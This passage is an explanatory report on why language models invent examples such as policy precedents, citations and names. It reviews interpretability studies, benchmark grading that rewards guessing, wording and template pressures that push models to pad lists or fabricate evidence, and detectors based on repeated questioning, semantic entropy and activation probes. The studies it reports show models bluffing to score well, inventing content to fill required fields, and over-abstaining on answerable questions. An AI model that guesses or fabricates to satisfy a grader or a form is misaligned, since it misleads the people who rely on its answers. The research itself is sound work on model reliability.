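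To see what had changed, the researchers looked at features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a famous person. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. Michael Jordan's name activates other features that mark a known person or a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

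The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-answer features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, so this pathway is probably only part of the mechanism.

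In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that responded almost exclusively to one group across all four types of name.

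In the smallest Gemma model, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, though, the model described Wilson Brown, a made-up player, as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

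They also found that this happens partly because the unknown-name feature makes later parts of the model, which normally retrieve facts about the name, attend to it less. The features were already present in the base model, so later training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

In the experiment closest to a request for a precedent, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and co-author of the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It had apparently learned to recognise his name but not which papers he wrote.

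A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a similar gap between recognition and knowledge. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but the recognition features could still steer its answers.

All these models are small or old by now. Lindsey and colleagues also chose cases where their method had worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

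### Real organisations and made-up compounds

If a writer asks which levy a famous city has introduced, the city's name might suppress the "can't answer" features, as Karpathy's did, even if the model has learned nothing about a levy. This would explain why assistants credit real organisations with programmes they never ran, but it is an inference, and no experiment has traced such a case. The false claim about UBS in the KPMG report fits this explanation, though a tool that misread its search results could have produced the same sentence.

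It is less clear that a model would treat a name such as the Quiet Kerb Partnership as familiar just because each word in it is familiar. The few relevant examples from Ferrando and colleagues suggest it would not. Their unknown-name feature responded to "20 Angry Men", presented as a film, and "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, though each differs by only one word from a famous title.

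Many models nevertheless accept made-up names, as PhantomBench showed. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The prompt allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of replies treated the species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. These tests recorded only the answers, so they can't show whether the names seemed familiar to the models or the models had only a weak tendency to abstain.

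A request for three cities, unlike the prompts in all these tests, contains a topic but no name. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can also suppress the "can't answer" features. If so, a much-discussed subject such as road charging might switch them off even when the model has no second city with a night levy to name. The city it then writes will probably be a familiar one, so the unfamiliar-name features would not activate. Nobody seems to have tested whether either of these things happens.

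### A direction for abstention

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a more general signal. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, for example by asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* or who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. For 64 such pairs, they averaged the model's internal activity over each side and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the difference to length 1, they had a direction r, which they could add to the activity x at a chosen layer:

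new x = x + m × r

A positive m should push the model towards abstaining, and a negative m towards answering. Both worked in some of the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, while random directions had no clear effect. But pushing towards abstention also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, so a developer who used this method to prevent invented examples could make the model falsely say it has none.

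The researchers computed similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests overlapped slightly, with a similarity of 0.19 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model first replied that it did not recall any such character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who does not exist.

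This suggests that making a model less likely to refuse requests on safety grounds could also make it more likely to invent names. But this is a single example, and the study's main measurements covered only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were true. The study tested two models, both with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why a guess scores at least as well

Further training reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring undermines this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right, and the two options tie when it has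 none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that rates answers from 1 to 10, but an answer that admits ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

Scoring models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

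Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a team that ranked models by accuracy would have reason to drop the safeguard.

The incentive clearly exists, but its effect on invented examples is uncertain. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. However, neither version of the paper compares otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. The four leading models abstained more when the question stated a larger penalty for errors, but at the two highest penalties they would still have scored better by never answering. The rules of the test they are taking therefore do not fully explain their tendency to guess.

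### When many names would do

A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, but a request for a city that tried a policy may have several. This makes the first example easier, since the model only has to know one such city. The estimate based on facts that appear once assumes a single right answer, so it doesn't carry over directly to these requests. The first city on a list is likely to be the best documented. By the third, the model may have run out of cities it knows. If the pretraining argument is right, inventions should become more common further down a list, which researchers could easily check.

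Open-ended requests are also harder to grade. SimpleQA has an answer key, but no key lists every city with a night levy, so a person or another model may have to judge whether an answer sounds right. Let q be the chance that this grader accepts a false example. The average score for naming a city is then:

p + (1 − p) × q

If no city has the levy, p is zero. With a reliable answer key, q is also zero, and an invented example scores no better than an admission that the model has none. If the grader accepts half of all false examples, an invented one scores 0.5 points on average and an admission scores zero. Right-or-wrong grading may therefore favour invention more strongly for policy examples than for the factual questions that Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss. They note that language models do some of the grading in four of their ten benchmarks and may occasionally accept a bluff.

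Lists create another problem. To extend their theory to longer answers, Kalai and colleagues count any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. Under that rule, an answer with City A and one invented city counts the same as an answer with three invented cities. A grader who insists on three cities would also fail an assistant that truthfully stopped after City A. Giving a third of a point for each real city would reward City A, but without a deduction for false ones, the assistant could still add two guesses without lowering its score.

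### Objections to the grading explanation

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the idea that models are rewarded for guessing isn't new. The 2025 paper makes a similar point about right-or-wrong grading. According to the article, the newer claim is that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem, though one such change, deducting points for wrong answers, is also an old idea.

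Greater accuracy and web search are unlikely to eliminate the problem. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Search makes a good guess more likely and may turn up a real second city. But when it finds nothing, as with no-example requests, the usual scoring still favours supplying a name.

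The paper examines public benchmarks, but developers also design their own rewards for reinforcement learning, which outsiders rarely see. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. A developer that rewarded its models for admitting what they don't know could offset some of the pressure from public rankings, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest this is possible.

Grading also can't explain why models' hallucination rates differed so widely in PhantomBench, since their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Grading alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented an answer about Karpathy but declined to give one about Batson, because the same training produced both replies. The familiarity features explain that difference better, though grading may help explain why developers have not trained models to abstain more readily on both questions.

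## How the wording and format of a request add pressure

The same model can make things up far more often under one request than under another. For example, the request "Give me three case studies of cities that cut noise with a night delivery levy, and put them in this template" presupposes that such levies exist, sets the number of examples and requires the answer to fit a template. The tests of these pressures used made-up festivals, trivia, emails and social media posts rather than policy precedents.

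### Taking the example for granted

PhantomBench asked models several questions about each made-up name. Questions such as "Where did it take place?" presuppose that the event happened, whereas "Does it exist?" doesn't. Jung and Gonen found that Gemini 3.6 Flash treated made-up entities as real 9% of the time when asked whether they existed, 14% when asked for a date, 28% for a place and 31% for the meaning of the name. For GPT-OSS 20B at low effort, the rate rose from 5% on existence to 62% on meaning and 80% on place. A few models hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7% on existence and 8% on meaning, and its rates on dates and places were even lower.

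Presupposition probably isn't the only cause. Asking when something began presupposes its existence at least as strongly as asking what its name refers to, yet Gemini's rate was half as high on the "when" question. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions leave more room for invention because many answers would sound right. On made-up technical terms, models also did worse when asked for a term's main advantages or the three things most similar to it than when asked for a date or place. A request for a city with a levy is similarly open, since almost any large city would sound plausible.

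A false assumption may also do more harm when the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 facts with different framings. Some prompts presupposed a falsehood, for example by asking how many inhabitants London, capital of France, has. Others stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. On 16 of the facts, the model went wrong with the first kind of prompt but not the second, and the reverse happened on only one. One small model and 25 facts are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, "How far did noise fall after City C introduced its levy?" would be riskier than "Does City C have a levy?" because it draws attention to the noise instead of the levy.

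*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reports the test closest to advocacy drafting. It used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, with a request about each one worded at five levels of insistence. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. At the most neutral level, the user asked the model to verify this. At the fourth, the user mentioned credible sources and asked for help with an article confirming it, and at the fifth, the user simply demanded a report confirming it.

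Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, disagreed with 84% of the false claims when the wording was neutral and 59% when it was most insistent. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 79% to 63%, and GPT-OSS 20B's from 79% to 30%. On true claims, insistent wording raised Gemini's accuracy from 80% to 91%, so it seems to have made Gemini more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true.

The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always at the two levels where the user asked for a piece of writing. Asking for a report changes both the task and the assumption in the request, so the test can't show which change led to the fabrication. A campaigner who asks for "a paragraph showing that night levies work" is likewise requesting a piece of writing and assuming that the levies work.

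### Asking for more examples than the model has

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of asking for a set number of answers. They had language models complete 25-item lists for 95 trivia questions, each of which had far fewer than 25 right answers. One model, asked to list 25 planets in our solar system, gave the eight real ones, followed by Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It then repeated the later names until the list was full.

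Across the models and question sets tested, correct items came first, then wrong ones, then repetitions, much more consistently than chance would produce. This fits the earlier prediction that errors become more common further down a list. The wrong planets are also real objects that orbit the sun, so they are close to correct answers rather than invented from nothing. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and many had no training in following instructions, so the results are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs today.

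Even lists of a reasonable length are hard for models to recall. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 questions, each with 3 to 10 right answers drawn from Wikipedia tables. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 36.5%. F1 combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the model lists. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on plain lists but only 24.9% on questions that also required details of each item, such as who received an award and whether they won.

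The length of the list had only a modest effect. Every question had at least three right answers, which suggests that requesting a set number of examples does most harm when the number exceeds how many exist or how many the model can supply accurately. Requesting details about each example could matter more. A request for three cities, each with the year of adoption, the charge and the change in noise complaints, requires twelve facts instead of three. An assistant with information about City A's levy may have none about complaints there, and would have to leave a gap or invent a detail.

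In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave models the text to search, so the models did not have to rely on memory. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements. The prompt asked for every item of a certain kind and included a schema, a machine-readable description of the answer's required format. A schema can set a minimum number of entries.

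One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

Across the documents with fewer items than the minimum, stating the minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. To exclude mistakes that the models made even without a number, Barali and Paudel looked at documents that a model had listed correctly when it saw no number. Adding a minimum made 35% of those lists too long, compared with only 5% for a maximum. When a document already had enough items, a minimum did not lengthen the list. The models were therefore adding entries to reach the minimum when the document had too few items.

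By the study's automatic labels, 63% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, as in the email, and about 30% were invented. A correction based on the researchers' own labels lowers the invented share to 23%. Around half of the extra entries passed a check that their words appeared in the source document.

City B is the equivalent in the levy briefing. It restricts night deliveries, so it could easily end up as the second of three cities. A colleague who confirms only that City B has a night delivery policy may let it through, so the colleague has to check for the charge itself.

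### Boxes that have to be filled

Many organisations now use templates in which software puts each part of a model's answer into a separate box. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) varied only the answer format to test whether such forms cause models to invent content. Thirteen models received social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in one of three formats: ordinary prose, a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and a form with required fields and no such option. The models had no replies to draw on, so any specific description of the reaction was an invention.

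| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 almost always admitted that it had no replies to go on, but it always invented a reaction when a form required one. Haiku invented none because it refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials, which software expecting a completed form would treat as a failure. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet invented reactions in nearly every trial whatever the format, so the form can't have been the cause.

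All nine open-weight models invented a reaction every time the form required one. When they had the option to decline, they still invented one in 60 to 100% of trials.

Most of these figures rest on 40 trials. That is enough to establish the jump for GPT-5.5, whose 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 13% in prose and 91 to 100% with required fields, but Sonnet's drop from 98 to 90% could easily be chance.

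Results also depended on the subject. In a second test, with 20 trials per format, the models saw customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 behaved as before, inventing details about the customer in 0% of prose trials and 100% of trials with required fields. None of the three Claude models invented any in any format, even though Sonnet had readily invented a crowd's mood in the earlier test. Neither test shows what Sonnet would do with a field asking for a city's levy.

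The type of box mattered too. On the tickets, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed set of words, and it invented a mood in all 20 trials. In the free-text box for a quotation, it never invented a quote and wrote that none was available. A briefing template might have a text box headed "Case study" and a menu headed "Outcome" with the choices positive, mixed and negative. If no second city has a levy, the assistant can say so in the text box, but every menu choice implies that there was a scheme to assess.

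Requiring a case study sets a minimum of one. Barali and Paudel tested the effect of such a minimum on 105 documents that contained no item of the kind requested. With no minimum, the models still listed something 35% of the time. That rose to 42% when the prompt included a minimum of one, and to 82% when the software enforced it by preventing the model from finishing with an empty list. A compulsory case study box in a template can have the same effect, even if its designer doesn't think of it as asking for a number.

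PhantomFill and "Padding to k" both concern supplied material, where the model only had to notice that something was missing from the text. A model asked to recall a city with a levy would have to judge the limits of its own memory, and a requested number or a form could affect that judgment more or less than it affects noticing a gap in a text. Calling an unseen reaction "mixed" is also a smaller fabrication than crediting City C with a levy, and some models might do the first but not the second.

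### What writers and template designers can change

The levy request could instead read: "Has any city adopted a charge on lorries that unload at night? List those you know of, even if there is only one or none. List similar measures separately." No study has tested this wording as a whole, but some evidence supports its parts.

A writer can first ask whether a real example exists, the kind of question most models in PhantomBench handled best. The writer can also ask for facts before requesting a draft, since the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested were much better at rejecting a false claim when asked to verify it than when told to write a report confirming it. The writer can then give the assistant the confirmed examples and ask for a persuasive paragraph about them.

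The second sentence drops the minimum. Barali and Paudel compared several ways of stating or softening a number, using documents that held fewer items than the number given:

| What the request said | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| A minimum | 55.4% |
| A minimum, with a line saying that fewer is fine | 31% |
| A maximum | 35.7% |
| "Up to" a number, in the instructions | 42.7% |
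| "Exactly" a number, in the instructions | 50.9% |
| A minimum that the software enforced | 90.1% |
| An enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Saying that fewer is fine removed the effect of the minimum on average, but the models then left out 24% of the real items, compared with 17% when the request gave no number. In a levy briefing, that might mean omitting City A. Four of the larger models, which the researchers ran through hosted services, still gave longer lists with this line than with no number. Asking for "up to three" also made overlong lists more common than giving no number.

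When there was nothing to find and the form demanded one item, an "N/A" option cut the share of lists containing any entry from 82% to 30%, slightly below the share with no minimum. The option helped less when the form demanded three or five items, and half of those lists were still too long. A designer who needs a case study section should therefore ask for one example rather than three, and let the assistant mark it "none found". Every menu attached to the section needs the same option, because GPT-5.5 used it reliably. The open-weight models in PhantomFill did not, so a team using an open-weight model should test the template on a few cases where it knows that no example exists.

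Showing the model an example of an empty answer may also help. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3, a much older model, sample questions, some with no answer, such as which countries border Fiji. It compared writing "None" as the answer to those questions with leaving the answer blank. "None" seemed to make the model drop answers it was unsure of. When the model was asked for firms' parent companies, 77% of the answers it gave were right with "None", compared with 59% with a blank. But a blank worked better for two of the five kinds of question, and the comparison did not include prompts without any empty examples.

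The third sentence in the revised request provides a separate list where the model can mention City B without presenting it as an example of a levy. This is an inference from the padding results. The list would still need checking. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had correctly declined to describe a made-up thing, and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

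If the writer already has council papers or a report on road charges, supplying them should help much more than any rewording. In ListQA, adding the Wikipedia page that contained the answer raised models' scores by 34 to 65 percentage points. The writer should still leave out the minimum, as the padding in the email example shows.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Asking again when a list is too short is probably the most tempting mistake. When a list fell below the minimum, Barali and Paudel sent it back with the error message that software would normally produce. Among the lists they returned to Qwen3.5-9B, the share with too many items rose from 10 to 69%. For Kimi K3, a larger model, it rose from 14 to 78%. The error message repeated the minimum, so the models were following instructions. In a chat, the equivalent is to reply "I asked for three" when the assistant has truthfully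 stopped after City A. The researchers did not test an error message that also allowed fewer items.

When a request stated a minimum number of items, Qwen3.5-9B produced overlong lists 81 to 83% of the time with reasoning switched on, compared with 43 to 47% with it off. For nearly nine out of ten of the overlong lists produced with reasoning on, the reasoning contained a phrase acknowledging that the document had too few items.

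Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. Ivgi and colleagues told models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all the instruction-trained models gave more wrong items than they did without the instruction. Usman explicitly banned guessing people's reactions, which cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When models had to fill in a form with required fields, however, the ban made no difference to four of the six, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. An organisation that adds "never invent examples" to its instructions could therefore lose the benefit if a colleague makes the case study box compulsory.

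A general instruction to check every assumption can cause the opposite error, in which the model rejects a true assumption. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that made models better at rejecting false presuppositions usually also made them reject true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked individual presuppositions with web search, it rejected 94 to 96% of the false ones, but also 24% of the true ones in a general set and 69% of the true ones about cancer. In a levy briefing, the same error would be to wrongly deny the City A example.

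Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the writer's assumptions are wrong. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, Wang and colleagues found a false presupposition in about 13. If p is that share, a checking instruction improves the average score only if:

gain on false presuppositions ÷ loss on true ones > (1 − p) ÷ p

At 13%, the gain has to be almost seven times the loss, and simply asking the question scored best in the tests. If a third of a team's requests assumed a precedent that did not exist, the gain would only have to be twice the loss, which a team looking for obscure municipal pilots might accept.

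## Detecting an invented example from the model's own signals

A model can invent an example even when the request is carefully worded, and the reply may give no sign of which example is invented. When a model is asked several times about an invented programme, its answers tend to change, and its internal activity often differs from when it writes about something real. Researchers have used both signals to build detectors that work without looking anything up. They tested these detectors on academic references, trivia, biographies and similar material, so their accuracy on policy precedents is unknown.

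### Asking again in a new conversation

When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, they got three different dates. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this kind of disagreement to detect invented references. They had each model list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each model's 1,000 titles to score the detector. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles.

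The detector used only the model. In the indirect version, the researchers asked the model in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had it rate how far the lists of authors overlapped. Little overlap suggested an invented title. They borrowed this approach from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. In the direct version, they asked the model ten times whether the work existed and took the share of "yes" answers. A model can easily answer "yes" ten times to a plausible title, but it is less likely to make up the same authors each time.

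Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen invented item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For GPT-4, the indirect questions scored 0.88 and the best direct question scored 0.89. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model, though no method worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

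The indirect version fails when an invented title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect version can also flag a real title as invented, because a model may know the title but not who wrote it.

A writer can question the model about City C's supposed levy in a similar way, starting a new conversation for each question because the model may otherwise repeat what it wrote before. "Who runs it?" is a poor question if City C has a well-known transport authority, since the model will probably name that authority whether or not the levy exists. The start date and the charge per lorry are better things to ask about because they are harder to guess from the city's name. Agrawal and colleagues similarly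 suggested adding questions about a reference's year and venue.

These questions presuppose that the levy exists, which is normally a bad idea. It is acceptable here because the writer only wants to see whether the answers agree and should not use them in the briefing. If the model gives different years, such as 2016, 2019 and 2021, or replies that it can't identify such a levy, the writer should check the example before anything else in the draft.

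A later and much larger test also found that repeated citations are more likely to be real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 academic citations from ten models and made some requests three times. Citations that appeared in only one of the three runs matched a real publication 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those that appeared in at least two. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 17% for titles produced by only one model to 87% for two models and 96% for three or more.

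Those figures probably overstate how well repetition separates real works from invented ones. Naser counted a citation as real only if it closely matched a database record, and more than half of the citations that failed this test were probably real papers with some details wrong. Repetition may therefore also have separated accurate citations from garbled ones.

Keeping only repeated answers would also discard many real examples, since more than a quarter of the citations that appeared once were real. Local precedents are especially likely to be lost, because a model trained on little text about a scheme may mention it only occasionally. Agreement between closely related models also deserves less weight, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more of their citations than most pairs of models did.

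### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Three dates are easy to compare by eye, but ten answers in different words are not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of how much such answers differ in meaning. It takes one question and has the model answer it about ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. In reply to a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in the same group. The semantic entropy is:

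H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a group, and the sum runs over all groups. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers that fall in the group. This version needs only the text of the answers and performed about as well as one that also used the model's probabilities.

Suppose a writer asks ten times who runs the Quiet Kerb Partnership, the invented body from earlier:

| Answer | Times given | p | −p log p |
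|---|---|---|---|
| A transport charity | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| A group of councils | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| A hauliers' association | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| A university | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total (H)** | **10** | **1.0** | **1.28** |

With natural logarithms, H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. If nine answers about City A's real levy named the council's transport department and one named the port authority, H would be 0.33. A cut-off of 0.8 would flag the partnership and pass the levy. However, a team would have to choose its own cut-off by testing the method on examples it had already checked.

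The writer should count abstentions separately. If the model replied ten times that it knew of no such partnership, H would also be 0, although those answers don't support the example.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. The grouping step can also make mistakes. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the model looked uncertain about a date it had right. A levy that a council approved in 2018 and introduced in 2019 could cause the same error.

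### Why asking for any example breaks the measure

Repeating the original request ten times and measuring how much the answers differ is not a reliable way to detect an invented example. Semantic entropy treats different answers as conflicting, but a request for any example can have many correct answers. Suppose the writer asks for a city that charges cars to enter its centre, and the model names London four times, Stockholm three times, Milan twice and Singapore once. All four cities have such a charge, but H is 1.28, the same as for the invented partnership.

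*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used 539 pairs of matched questions to measure how much worse uncertainty estimates get when a question has more than one right answer. One question in each pair had a single right answer, while the other accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The study tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models. It scored each by how well it ranked answers from most to least reliable, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

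All 16 methods did worse when several answers were valid. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, so it still provided some information. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26. A writer who asks for a city and then asks "How sure are you?" is using roughly this method. Scores might fall even further for a request that dozens of cities could satisfy, because some of the test questions had only a few valid answers.

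The remedy is to ask for examples once, pick one name from the reply, and ask a question about it that has only one right answer. "In what year did Stockholm begin charging cars?" works because two different years can't both be right.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same idea to check GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they measured how much the new answers and the original claim disagreed. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

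The question also has to be about the feature for which the writer cites the example, because a model can give City C's population correctly ten times and still have invented its levy.

### Probes that read the model's activity

Repeated questioning multiplies the computation needed for each example and can only begin once there is a draft. A probe, which is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, can run while the model writes. The familiarity features described earlier suggest that a probe could detect invented examples, since some of that activity reflects whether the model recognises a name.

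Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented entities (names, dates, citations and similar details). They asked models for long answers with as many specifics as possible, on subjects including court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers.

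The simplest probe calculates a score for each token:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The list of numbers h describes the model's activity at that token, in a layer close to the output. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a whole name. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model itself.

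On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Method | AUC | Invented entities caught when 10% of real ones are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy was smaller for short answers. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 and the simple probe scored 0.92. A briefing is more like the long answers, where the probes were clearly better.

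Users of a commercial assistant usually can't see its internal activity, but a probe attached to one model can also examine text that another model wrote. In tests with five open models, this usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. A think tank could in principle run an open model with a probe on its own computers and use it to check drafts from a commercial assistant. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model hasn't stored some of the facts needed to check what a larger one writes.

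Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, also found that one model's activity can reveal another model's errors. They trained classifiers to find the exact token where a hallucination began. Classifiers using an outside model's activity could match or beat those using the activity of the model that wrote the text, and the outside model was sometimes smaller. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about drafts from a leading commercial assistant.

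Policy examples could be harder for probes than these scores suggest, partly because the training labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labelling system caught 81% of deliberately inserted errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also labelled an entity a hallucination when there was too little information about it on the web. Such labels could teach a probe to flag a small council's real pilot programme because few people have written about it.

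Probes are also designed to detect invented things, but many invented examples falsely connect real ones. City C and lorry levies both exist, for instance, but City C's lorry levy is invented. Obeso and colleagues describe such errors as the core limitation of their approach, although their labels sometimes covered a whole false phrase. A probe is therefore more likely to catch an invented name, such as the Quiet Kerb Partnership, than City C's levy.

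The researchers also let the probe interrupt the model and replace a suspicious answer with an admission that it didn't know. On short factual questions, the remaining answers were more often right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. In a levy briefing, many of the correct answers removed would be examples like City A.

### Errors that the model repeats

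If a model answers 2019 every time someone asks when City C's levy began, repeating the question won't reveal any error. Semantic entropy will be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model returned the same wrong answer five times, so semantic entropy rated the answer as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that vary at random, and they excluded consistent errors from the start.

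*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in its main answer and all 15 further samples. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. With a larger model, a writer may therefore get fewer errors overall, but asking the same question repeatedly may miss a larger share of them.

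Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did better than semantic entropy on consistent errors, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested detection scores on 16 models and similarly found that the scores tracked the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their correctness. It argues that without outside knowledge, such methods can measure only the model's confidence or its agreement with itself.

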